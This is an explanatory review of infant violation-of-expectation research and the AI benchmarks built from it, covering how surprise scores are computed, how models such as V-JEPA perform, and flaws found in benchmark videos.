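# Intuitive psychology and intuitive physics benchmarks for AI: which common-sense abilities each can test

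## What intuitive physics and intuitive psychology are, and how infants are tested for them

Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding of how objects behave. Someone who sees a cup slide past the edge of a table expects it to fall, even without having studied mechanics. Intuitive psychology is the everyday understanding of why people and animals act as they do. Someone who sees a neighbour walk to a car, pat their pockets and turn back to the house assumes that the neighbour wants to drive and has gone back for the keys.

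Psychologists have spent some forty years studying how much of this understanding babies have. Since about 2018, AI researchers have turned the babies' tests into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems with one another and sometimes with people. In this field, "agent" means the person, animal or animated figure being watched, and the machine watching it is called the AI system or the model.

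### What there is to expect of objects and agents

The physics benchmarks draw mostly on four principles. Permanence, which some researchers call persistence, means that an object continues to exist when nobody can see it. Continuity means that an object exists without gaps in time and moves along an unbroken path, so a ball rolling behind two separate pillars must appear in the space between them. Solidity means that one solid object cannot pass through another. Gravity here means only that unsupported objects fall. Permanence and continuity overlap, since an object that stopped existing behind a screen and came back later would violate both.

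*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) lists four things that infants expect of agents. First, agents have goals, and those goals are objects, not places. Second, agents have preferences, which are specific to each agent. When 9- and 13-month-olds had watched one actor keep choosing a toy, they looked longer if that actor then reached for the other toy, but they did not expect a different actor to share the preference. Third, agents act efficiently, taking the route that requires the least effort in their surroundings. Fourth, agents perform instrumental actions, which are steps they take only because a further goal depends on them. One-year-olds, for instance, understand that a person who pulls a cloth is after the toy on it.

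In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) offers a test for whether an action is instrumental. It is instrumental if we would not expect it when the goal did not require it. For example, people pull the cork from a wine bottle to get at the wine, so we don't expect them to do it when the bottle is empty.

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a flat scene. People who watch it see a large triangle chasing two smaller shapes that want to get away. Infant researchers and benchmark designers have both used this effect to test the understanding of goals with shapes that have no faces or hands.

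### Violation of expectation

Babies cannot answer questions, so for much of the twentieth century psychologists inferred what babies understood from what they did with their hands. Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the field, noticed that infants younger than about 9 months do not search for a toy covered with a cloth, and he concluded that for them the hidden toy no longer exists. Young infants are bad at coordinating actions of any kind, so other psychologists suspected that they could not manage the two actions needed to get the toy back, lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy.

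Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, avoided the problem by using a test that required only looking. They seated each infant in front of a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor. The screen swung up and away from the infant through 180 degrees and then back, like a drawbridge. Each infant watched this repeatedly until bored. The experimenters counted an infant as bored when its looking time over three trials in a row had fallen by at least half compared with the first three, which took about seven trials.

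The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen, in its path, and alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and rotated the full 180 degrees, as though the box were gone, then swung back to reveal the box in its original place. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage. Observers who could not see the stage timed how long each infant looked, and a trial ended once the infant had looked away for two seconds. The 21 infants, whose average age was 5 months and 12 days, looked reliably longer at the impossible event.

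To find that event odd, an infant must believe that the box is still there behind the screen and that the screen cannot go through it. The result is therefore evidence that infants understand both object permanence and solidity well before the age at which Piaget's infants began to search for hidden objects.

In the violation-of-expectation method, the researcher first familiarizes the infant with a scene, then shows two outcomes that match as closely as possible except that one breaks the principle being tested, and compares looking times. Some researchers repeat the opening scene until the infant's interest drops, which they call habituation. Others show it a fixed number of times.

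Infants look longer at things that are new to them, whether or not those things are strange. Baillargeon and her colleagues therefore designed the drawbridge study so that novelty and a broken expectation predicted opposite results. They first showed infants the full swing until it bored them, so the impossible event was a familiar movement and the possible event, the shorter swing, was a new one. An infant who had forgotten about the box should have looked longer at the shorter swing, and only an infant who still had the box in mind should have looked longer at the full swing. If the infants had been familiarized with the shorter swing instead, both explanations would have predicted longer looking at the full swing, and the result would have told the researchers very little.

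To test whether infants simply prefer a big swing to a small one, Baillargeon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 other infants and the box off to one side, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it, but only in the first pair of trials. Baillargeon later replicated the main result with four-and-a-half-month-olds, and with those three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

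Researchers cannot always set novelty against expectation. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) describes a gravity test in which a ball rolls along a platform and comes to rest either on it or in mid-air beyond its edge. Both outcomes look equally new, so novelty gives infants no reason to look longer at one than the other.

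Some physics tests have no familiarization. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes a 1993 test in which a gloved hand released a box either on a platform or in the air beside it, and the box stayed where it was in both cases. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the box in the air. This difference in looking time disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

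In tests of preference, the familiarization has to supply evidence as well as set the scene. An infant can arrive already expecting any unsupported box to fall, but nobody can know which of two toys a stranger likes before watching the stranger choose. The infant therefore has to draw a conclusion from the familiarization and apply it in the test that follows.

Kunin and colleagues pooled 76 studies of object and agent knowledge, with 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. The infants looked on average 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. This average is reliable over many babies but is a poor guide to any single baby. Infants also looked 1.7 seconds longer at a new but ordinary event than at the last showing of the old one, so visual change alone had an effect of about the same size.

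Psychologists still dispute what the longer looking times mean. Paulus (2022) argues that the field should stop using the method, whereas Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. Many critics suspect that small samples or visual differences between the events produce the effect. Kunin and colleagues found evidence against the visual explanation, since responses to unexpected events varied with the infants' age while responses to visual change varied with habituation. Their evidence on publication bias was mixed.

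### A hand and a jumping circle

Amanda Woodward's 1998 study tested whether infants understand goals, much as the drawbridge study had tested whether they understand hidden objects. Infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys, say a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. In one test event, the hand reached right, along a new path, for the same ball. In the other, it reached left, along the old path, for the bear. Infants looked longer at the second event, even though its movement was much more like the one they had seen before. They seem to have understood the reach as directed at the ball, which researchers call goal attribution. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) gives the infants' ages as 6 and 9 months, while Gandhi and colleagues give 5 and 9.

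Csibra points out that the infants might only have linked the hand to the ball it ended up holding, without thinking that the hand moved *in order to* get it. To show that infants do think this, a researcher has to change the circumstances so that a sensible agent would act differently, and then see whether the infant expects the different action.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, had already done this with an animation. A small circle approached a large one by jumping over a block in its way. Once the infants had grown used to this, the experimenters removed the block, and the small circle either made the same jump over empty space or went straight across. Only the straight path was a new movement, so infants who responded to novelty alone should have looked longer at it. Instead, the 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump,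 as did 9-month-olds in a follow-up study.

The control condition makes the result much stronger because it shows that the jump is not simply more fun to watch. Csibra, who worked on both studies, describes a second version of the opening animation in which the block stood behind the small circle, so the circle's jumps never cleared anything. Infants who had seen this version were no more surprised by the pointless jump than by the straight path, although their test events were exactly the same as the other group's. The jump became odd only to infants who had first seen it serve a purpose.

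This psychology test also requires some intuitive physics. The first jump makes sense only to a viewer who assumes solidity, meaning that the circle cannot pass through the block. A system without that assumption could fail the test even if it knew a good deal about goals.

### Goals are not beliefs

None of these experiments requires any idea of what the agent *thinks*. Philosophers and psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean attributing mental states to others, most often perceptions and beliefs, such as what someone can see, knows, or wrongly takes to be true. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish these from intentional states, such as goals and preferences, and state that their benchmark tests only the intentional ones. Most other infant-style agent tests have the same limit.

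In these scenes, the block, the toys and the route are all in plain view, so the circle's beliefs about them are always true. An observer can predict its path from the layout and the goal alone, and tracking what the circle knows would not improve the prediction. Beliefs matter in a different sort of scene, such as one in which somebody moves a set of keys while their owner is out of the room. The observer then has to predict that the owner will look in the wrong place.

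Csibra goes further and doubts that infants in the jumping-circle study attributed any mental state at all. On this account, they related the behaviour, the physical surroundings and the end state, all of which they could see or infer, and checked whether the behaviour was an efficient way to reach that end in those surroundings. The 1995 paper had credited 12-month-olds with the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) described the same results as evidence of a simpler ability and illustrated the difference with an old joke. Asked why the chicken crossed the road, one can answer "to get to the other side", which names only an outcome, or that it *wanted* to be there, which attributes a mental state to the chicken. Infants could produce these results using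 only the first kind of explanation, and so could an AI system.

### How the two domains came into AI

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made the best-known case for bringing this work into AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They called intuitive physics and intuitive psychology "developmental start-up software", meaning knowledge that is in place before a child attempts the sort of task that AI researchers were then giving to neural networks. They deliberately left open whether babies are born with this knowledge or learn it very early. Their argument depended on people having it by the time they start learning something new, and they thought the networks of the day lacked it.

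Their running example was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, a network that learned from the screen image and the score reached less than a tenth of a professional player's score. Improved versions reached up to 96 percent, also after a great deal of play. Two of the paper's authors watched a two-minute video of an expert and matched or beat the professional's score after at most 15 to 20 minutes of practice. The comparison was informal, and one reviewer objected that the network started from nothing while the humans had a lifetime of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. A person already sees the shapes on the screen as objects that persist and move in regular ways. A person who sees the expert avoid the birds also concludes that birds are dangerous, without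 first losing a life to one.

Even then, deep learning had made more progress on intuitive physics than on intuitive psychology. Lake and colleagues described a network that judged whether towers of two to four blocks would fall. It matched human performance on photographs of real towers, but needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgement. They wrote that deep networks had not yet been applied to scenes in which the viewer has to work out agents' goals and relationships.

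This view described the systems of 2016, and part of it is now out of date. The authors were unsure whether a network trained only to predict would learn to represent objects and forces in a general way. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, trained a network to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, with no knowledge of objects built in. The network distinguished possible from impossible events far above chance on several of the principles, including object permanence. They could test this because AI researchers had already adopted the method used with infants. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, had rebuilt several of the classic infant experiments as computer-generated videos and replaced looking time with a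 number calculated from the model's predictions.

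## How a test turns an AI system's surprise into a score

Benchmark designers can't measure an AI system's looking time, so they use a surprise score instead, which rises the further a video departs from what the model predicted. Computing the score takes several steps, and a different choice at one of them can turn a pass into a fail.

### From a video to a score

IntPhys is a physics benchmark made with a video-game engine. Its training set, described in *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018), contains 15,000 short videos of objects moving and colliding, all of them physically possible. Riochet and colleagues reasoned that impossible events never happen in the real world, so a model that has learned how objects behave should predict new possible events fairly well but make large errors on impossible ones. A model trained on labelled examples of both could instead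 learn what this benchmark's impossible videos happen to look like.

In agent benchmarks, too, the training examples all end as expected. BIB, by Gandhi and colleagues, provides 28,000 such background episodes, and *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of animated 3D scenes, provides 1,920 such training trials.

IntPhys groups its videos in matched sets of four. In a test of object permanence, each video opens with one or two objects, a screen rises to hide them, and the screen drops to reveal one or two objects. Two of the videos are possible (one stays one, two stay two) and two are impossible (one becomes two, two become one). Together, the two possible videos contain exactly the same frames, down to the pixel, as the two impossible ones, so a system can only tell them apart by the sequence of frames.

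The researchers then measure the model's prediction error from moment to moment. V-JEPA, the network that Garrido and colleagues tested, handles 16 frames at a time, or about two seconds of IntPhys video. It receives the first few frames and predicts the rest, and the surprise at that moment is the distance between the prediction and what the video showed. The window then moves forward two frames and the process repeats. If the model predicts that a ball will come out from behind a screen and no ball comes, the error should jump.

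The last two steps are to reduce this string of errors to one score per video and to compare the scores within each pair. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the unexpected video has the higher score:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,S(\text{unexpected}_i) > S(\text{expected}_i)\,\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *S* is a video's surprise score, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model that orders 400 of 500 pairs correctly scores 80 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent. IntPhys instead compares the total score of the two possible videos in each set with the total score of the two impossible ones.

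The score depends only on which video in a pair produces the higher error, however small the difference. On object permanence in IntPhys, V-JEPA's average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. That gap is smaller than the ordinary variation between scenes, and it can be detected reliably only because each video is compared with a near-identical partner.

Riochet and colleagues also report a harder score, which ignores the matched sets and measures how often a model rates a random possible video as more plausible than a random impossible one. When the number of objects changed in plain view, one of their networks got 9 percent of the matched sets wrong but 33 percent of the unmatched comparisons. The unmatched comparisons are harder because an impossible event in a simple scene can be easier to predict than a possible event in a busy one. The adults in the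 study rated one video at a time, so their accuracy is not strictly comparable with a model's pairwise accuracy.

Even the 50 percent baseline depends on how well the possible and impossible videos are matched. Garrido and colleagues ran 20 untrained networks, which had learned no physics, through the same tests. The networks scored 51 to 52 percent on IntPhys but averaged 58 percent on the support test of another benchmark, GRASP, whose possible and impossible videos also differ in ways unrelated to physics.

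### The maximum or the mean

Suppose a model produces the following errors at four moments in each video. The numbers are invented.

| | Errors | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, expected | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pair A, unexpected | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| Pair B, expected | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Pair B, unexpected | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

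In pair A, the unexpected video has one sharp spike in surprise but is otherwise easy to predict. The maximum orders the pair correctly, while the mean dilutes the spike and gets the order wrong. In pair B, both videos share an early spike, perhaps because an object that no model could have predicted enters the frame. The two maximums tie, which counts as a failure, but the mean orders the pair correctly.

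IntPhys scores a video by its least plausible moment, because one impossible frame makes the whole video impossible and the model isn't told where to look for it. BIB also uses the single most unexpected step, because Gandhi and colleagues found that alternatives such as the mean consistently produced lower scores. Garrido and colleagues use the mean surprise to compare paired videos, following earlier physics models, and the maximum to judge single videos. For single videos testing object permanence, switching from the mean to the maximum widened the gap between impossible and possible videos from roughly 0.01 to 0.03.

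How closely the paired videos match probably explains much of this disagreement. When two physics videos are identical except for one event, their ordinary errors cancel, so taking the mean loses little. In an agent test, the expected and unexpected videos often show different routes to different objects, so the ordinary errors do not cancel, and pair A is a realistic case. Shu and colleagues have the model predict the agent's whole path and use the distance between that path and the real one as the surprise score, which avoids frame-by-frame errors.

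Researchers also choose other settings, and they tend to report whichever give the best results. For each physical principle, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of opening frames that gave each model its highest score. They argued that they wanted to know whether the model had the necessary information at all. Fixing the number at two frames for every test lowered V-JEPA's score only a little. For *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder successor to IntPhys, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run in each category, except on a held-out set that they ran once. If a model guessed at random on the 506 pairs in the main set, the best of twelve independent runs would average between 53 and 54 percent, so a reported score in that range is very weak evidence that a model does better than chance.

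### Why agent tests need familiarization

A matched pair of videos is enough to test whether a model expects objects to be solid. A preference test also needs familiarization, as with infants, because the preference is specific to one agent and the model has to learn it before its surprise score is meaningful.

BIB shows eight familiarization trials before every test video. AGENT shows one to four videos, and its expected and unexpected endings follow the same opening. In the neural networks that both teams tested, one part condenses the familiarization into a short list of numbers describing the agent, and another part uses that list to predict what the agent will do next. A wrong answer can come from either part, and the researcher cannot tell which from the score alone.

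The principle that agents act efficiently looks more like physics, since infants expect it to hold for agents they have never met. But it is still only a default. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) says that agents act efficiently "unless evidence suggests otherwise", an exception that the principle of solidity doesn't have.

Some physics tests also need an introductory clip. In InfLevel-lab, a physics benchmark filmed with real objects, the solidity and gravity tests open with a clip of the objects to be used, and Garrido and colleagues point out that the tests are impossible without it. But that clip only shows what the objects are like. The rule that solid things block each other stays the same from trial to trial, whereas in a preference test the viewer has to work out the rule.

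Agent tests also include cases where the right response is to have no particular expectation. If a new agent appears after the familiarization, infants do not expect it to share the first agent's preference, and a good model's errors should be about equal whichever object the new agent chooses. Pairwise accuracy cannot measure this because it ranks the two outcomes in every pair. A model that rightly had no expectation about the new agent would score around 50 percent, as would a model that was guessing about everything.

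Gandhi and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a "no expectation" video with an unexpected one. In one of their tests, the model first sees either an agent making detours around a barrier or an agent making the same detours with no barrier there. Both agents then take a needlessly long path. This should be surprising only from the first agent, so the model passes if its error is higher for that agent. Passing shows that the model's expectation of efficiency is weaker for the second agent, though not that it is absent. A model that expected efficiency from every agent, but slightly less from those that had made needless detours, would still get a perfect score.

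### Pixels, learned representations and words

The simplest way to measure prediction error is in pixels. The model predicts the next image, and the researcher adds up the differences in colour between the predicted and actual images at every point. This error can be large for reasons that have little to do with physics. For example, a model might place a ball correctly but get its texture wrong. Piloto and colleagues note that a wrong prediction can reflect a small error of measurement rather than a mistaken idea about how objects behave. The error can also be small when something physically impossible happens, because a small object that disappears from a richly textured scene changes very few pixels. When Riochet and colleagues tried pixel prediction, their networks failed to predict convincing motion, especially for small objects on rich backgrounds. The researchers switched to predicting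 a simplified picture that marked each region only as object, screen or background.

V-JEPA predicts in a learned representation instead. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the video into lists of numbers, and training pushes it to keep what is predictable about a scene and discard fine detail. Prediction errors then relate more closely to the content of the scene. However, researchers don't choose what the encoder keeps, so it may discard a feature the test depends on or keep one they would prefer it to ignore, such as colour. The errors are also measured in units specific to each model, so researchers cannot use them to compare surprise between networks.

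A test can also measure a separate error for each object. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) tested a model this way with two objects that slid behind a screen, only one of which came out. The paper reports a higher error for the missing object when it should have reappeared, and again when the screen fell to reveal nothing behind it. An error tied to an object and a moment is much easier to interpret than a total for the whole video, but it requires a model that already divides the scene into objects.

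None of these measures works for multimodal language models, which accept video but reply only in text, so researchers question them in words. Garrido and colleagues showed each model two videos, told it that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in 10 to 15 percent of cases, for instance by replying that both were plausible, and the researchers counted those replies as errors. For an open model, Qwen2-VL, they could also see the probability it gave to each answer, which was usually close to one half.

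Bordes and colleagues asked models about one video at a time, and the results depended heavily on how the question was asked. The best wording for one model was often not the best for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it had to answer "yes" or "no" than when it had to answer 1 or 0, and Qwen2.5-VL could not follow the 1-or-0 instruction at all. Models usually did worse when given more frames. They sometimes gave different answers to the same question about the same video, even with the randomness setting at zero. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be more consistent.

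*PhyDetEx* (2025) found that most vision-language models tend to call a video plausible, and that changing the prompt substantially changes how often they do so. On a test with equal numbers of possible and impossible videos, a model that always says "plausible" scores 50 percent, the same as random guessing would on average. Asking a model to choose between two videos removes this bias, which is one reason *PhysVista* (2026) asks for such a choice as well as a rating from 1 to 5.

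A model can also choose the right answer from the text alone, without using the video. *TRAVL* (2025) checks for this with a blind test, in which language models answer multiple-choice questions about videos they have not seen. In an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos, each question offers one plausible answer and four implausible ones, and this imbalance alone nudges a model towards "implausible". For its new benchmark, *TRAVL* rewrote the answers whenever a model beat chance without the video.

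Testing a model with verbal questions can give it credit for knowledge of language that has nothing to do with what it was shown. It can also miss real knowledge because, as Riochet and colleagues point out, a system might have excellent physical expectations but be unable to connect them to language. Measuring prediction error avoids both problems, but the score doesn't show why the error was high or low, whereas a verbal answer can identify what the model flagged as wrong.

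### Whether prediction error is physical surprise

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind surprise scores, that a model whose predictions capture real physical principles will have lower errors on plausible videos than on implausible ones. Benchmarks rely on the converse, that lower errors on plausible videos show that the model understands physics. Two papers from November 2026 tested that inference, one by varying the events and the other by checking where in the picture the errors occurred.

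In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The sphere then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. It should stop at the platform and fall through the gap, so the other two combinations are physically impossible. Rendering 256 versions of the scene in all four combinations and three colour treatments produced 3,072 clips. The researchers gave a large version of V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, the first 12 frames of each clip and measured its error in predicting the other 36.

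Stopping produced the higher average error, and so the greater surprise, in both settings. This was correct over the gap, where stopping is impossible, but wrong on the platform, where stopping is the possible event. A model that simply predicted that falling things keep falling, regardless of what was beneath them, would give this pattern, although Hristov and colleagues do not establish the cause. Testing only with the gap would have made the network appear to know that unsupported objects fall. Using both settings equally would have exposed the problem, because any gains from preferring one kind of motion on half the pairs would be offset by losses on the rest. The sets of four in IntPhys follow the same logic.

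The researchers also set a single error threshold, above which a clip would count as impossible, and applied it to new scenes. Its accuracy, averaged over possible and impossible clips, was 53.9 percent overall, 80.7 percent over gaps and 27.1 percent on platforms. It wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the possible clips as impossible, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on the platform.

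In their other experiments, they looked for things besides physics that change the error. They tested a smaller V-JEPA 2 network with 192 videos of ordinary physical interactions. The average error was higher for clips that repeated a single frame than for the real videos, and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. The frozen clips are themselves unusual inputs, so these results show that the error depends on more than physics, but not how much of it physics accounts for.

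Colour also affects a different kind of network, one that predicts what will happen after a given action, such as a push. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a small model of this kind. Its error rose when an object suddenly jumped to another place, which its designers took as a sign of physical understanding. Hristov and colleagues confirmed that this model and two similar ones use the action they are given, since feeding them the wrong action raised the error. Changing the colour also raised it. In one of the other two models, a strong colour shift added about 0.050 to the error, while a wrong action added only 0.003. Objects don't normally change colour, so a sudden change is arguably a violation too, and not all of this sensitivity is a fault.

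V-JEPA 2 does contain a modest amount of physical information, though its prediction error is an unreliable way to measure it. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal representations of IntPhys 2 videos, and it distinguished possible from impossible events 58 percent of the time in scenes not used for training. Classifiers trained the same way on a pixel-predicting network, or on basic colour and motion statistics, performed at chance. The sphere experiment by Hristov and colleagues covers only one type of scene with a narrow range of cameras and lighting, so the reversal may not appear elsewhere.

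Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, asked whether the error arises where the violation is. For each pair of videos, they marked the first frame at which the possible and impossible versions differ, and the image patches where the object differs from then on. They compared the usual global score, which averages the error over the whole picture, with a local score limited to those patches.

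One comparison of the local and global scores used 150 pairs from a dataset modelled on infant experiments and a single V-JEPA network, at an early stage of training on video from cameras worn by young children. Both scores ordered 47 pairs correctly, only the local score was right on 24, only the global score on 19, and neither on 60. The two therefore disagreed on 28.7 percent of pairs. However, this is a weak test of whether the scores agree, because the network was right on fewer than half the pairs by either score.

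Their comparison of accuracy across networks is more worrying, because the results depended on which score was used. A V-JEPA network trained on head-camera recordings from three children scored about 80 percent on continuity with the global score but 54 percent with the local one. Most of its apparent success came from errors away from the object that broke the rule. A larger network trained on about two million general videos rose from about 68 percent with the global score to about 73 percent with the local one, so the global score had, if anything, understated its performance.

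Part of the 80 percent may be a real response to the violation. V-JEPA's encoder lets every patch of the image influence the others, so an object that jumps across the scene can also change the representation of the background. Xu and Cai's local score would miss the error this causes in those other patches.

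## Tests of continuity, solidity and gravity, and how AI systems score on them

V-JEPA, the network that Garrido and colleagues tested in February 2025, scored 98 percent on one physics benchmark and 62 percent on another. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 58 percent on a third. The scores differ partly because of the principles tested, since a model can do well on object persistence and poorly on solidity. The rest of the difference comes from the videos, which vary in realism and in how long they hide an object. The IntPhys videos also had a flaw that revealed the answers.

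### What each benchmark shows

IntPhys has three blocks of tests, all in simple computer-generated scenes. In the permanence block, an object appears or vanishes, sometimes in plain view and sometimes behind a screen. In the shape block, one object turns into another, such as a cube into a ball. In the continuity block, an object jumps from one place to another without crossing the space between them.

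Kevin Smith and colleagues published ADEPT, a model with a set of test videos of the same name, in 2019. Objects in these videos vanish, appear from nowhere, jump between screens or pass through a hidden wall. One scene recreates the drawbridge experiment, in which a screen folds flat over the spot where an object should be. In 2022, Piloto and colleagues published another set, Physical Concepts, with a model called PLATO. Physical Concepts covers permanence, continuity and solidity, as well as the principles that objects keep their shape and colour and that moving objects don't change direction for no reason.

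ADEPT and PLATO both get help with identifying the objects in a scene, while V-JEPA does not. Bordes and colleagues note that PLATO relies on masks that outline each object in the picture, and ADEPT on de-rendering, which converts the picture into a description of the objects in it. Success by such a model shows that a system can learn or apply the principles when the scene has already been divided into objects.

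InfLevel-lab, introduced by Luca Weihs and colleagues in 2022, uses videos of real objects. It has a solidity test, a gravity test and one test that covers both permanence and continuity. GRASP, a 2024 benchmark that uses simulated scenes, has the widest range, with separate tests for support (whether what is underneath an object can hold it up), inertia and collisions.

IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues released in June 2025, tests permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. Every test temporarily hides something. The team wanted the hiding to look natural because the artificial screens in IntPhys had lowered even people's scores. In some scenes the camera travels behind a wall and returns to its starting point, where the objects should be as they were before. In others the camera stays still and a cup, a sheet of fabric or a rising hot-air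 balloon blocks the view.

| Benchmark | Footage | Permanence | Continuity | Solidity | Gravity | Also tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | simple animation | yes | yes | no | no | constant shape |
| ADEPT | simple animation | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| Physical Concepts | simple animation | yes | yes | yes | no | constant shape and colour, inertia |
| InfLevel-lab | real film | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
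| GRASP | simulation | yes | yes | yes | yes | support, constant colour, inertia, collision |
| IntPhys 2 | photorealistic simulation | yes | yes | yes | no | immutability |

Of the six benchmarks, only GRASP and InfLevel-lab test gravity, so a high score on IntPhys 2, the newest, is not evidence that a model expects unsupported objects to fall.

### One scene in four videos

IntPhys 2 groups its videos in fours, as IntPhys does. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either changes course or continues straight.

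| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | possible | impossible, since the ball passes through the brick |
| No brick | impossible, since nothing was there to turn the ball | possible |

A model that relies on only one feature of the videos will score 50 percent on this test. If it rated every sudden turn as implausible, it would be right about both videos without a brick and wrong about both videos with one. If it rated every video with a brick as implausible, it would be right whenever the ball went straight and wrong whenever it turned. To do better, a model has to judge the ball's path by whether a brick was in the way.

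The two impossible videos break different expectations: in one, a ball passes through a brick, which violates solidity, and in the other, a ball swerves on an empty path, which violates inertia. So a model could get half of a "solidity" scene right without knowing that bricks stop balls.

Designers can use the same idea with verbal questions. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) discusses one such benchmark, *Minimal Video Pairs*, alongside IntPhys 2. The benchmark asks a model the same question about two nearly identical videos. The correct answers are opposite, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

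Matching balances what appears on the screen, but not how the designers made the videos. If making an impossible video leaves a trace that is absent from possible ones, a model can use that trace to tell them apart, regardless of what the ball does.

### What V-JEPA got right

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA without training it on any benchmark or on telling possible videos from impossible ones. Its pairwise accuracy was 98 percent on IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab. The other systems in the study, a network that predicted pixels and two multimodal language models, did only marginally better than untrained networks.

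To see which principles V-JEPA had learned, the researchers trained a smaller version five times on instructional videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks. The table shows its average accuracy in percent, with the untrained networks' average in brackets.

| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
| Continuity | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | scored under permanence |
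| Constant shape | 83.7 (51.7) | – | – |
| Constant colour | – | no reliable gain | – |
| Support | – | 98.1 (58.4) | – |
| Gravity | – | 74.9 (55.3) | no reliable gain |
| Inertia | – | 62.0 (54.3) | – |
| Solidity | – | no reliable gain | no reliable gain |
| Collision | – | no reliable gain | – |

V-JEPA did well at detecting when an object had disappeared but poorly on interactions between objects. Garrido and colleagues suspect that its frame rate is too low to capture collisions. The solidity and gravity tests in InfLevel-lab also require it to retain information from the opening clip. This memory requirement is a reasonable explanation for its failure on gravity, because the same network passed GRASP's gravity test. It is less convincing for solidity, which the network failed on both benchmarks. Of the two principles behind the drawbridge study, V-JEPA showed clear signs only of permanence.

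Garrido and colleagues used these results to challenge the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that humans have innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects. They argued that object permanence doesn't need to be built in if a network with no built-in notion of an object can learn it from video. They also found that a network of only 115 million parameters did much better than chance on IntPhys, as did one trained on just 128 hours of video. On the private IntPhys test set, V-JEPA matched or beat human volunteers on every principle. Both the model and the volunteers did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

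The claims about network size, hours of video and human-level performance all depend on IntPhys scores.

### The join in the IntPhys videos

Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, found a flaw in the IntPhys videos. Each impossible video joins the start of one possible video to the end of another. For example, cutting from a video of one object to a video of two while a screen hides the objects makes one object seem to turn into two. Each original video has its own faint grain, a variation of one or two steps on a brightness scale of 255, so the grain changes at the join.

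People can't see this change, but a computer can detect it. Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector that finds the first frame at which two paired videos differ, measures how much the still background changes in each video at that frame, and labels the video with the bigger change as impossible. The detector does not model objects or motion. It scored 99.8 percent on 6,480 pairs, the highest score any model could get. In 12 of the pairs, the two videos are identical or differ only in their last four frames, which no model processes.

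The possible and impossible videos in a set still contain exactly the same frames, as the designers intended. The order of the frames was supposed to differ only in the physics it showed, but it also reveals which videos are impossible. Garrido and colleagues had checked for unintended clues with their untrained networks, which scored close to 50 percent on IntPhys. The check missed the flaw, presumably because an untrained network predicts so badly that a slight change of grain makes no difference to its error.

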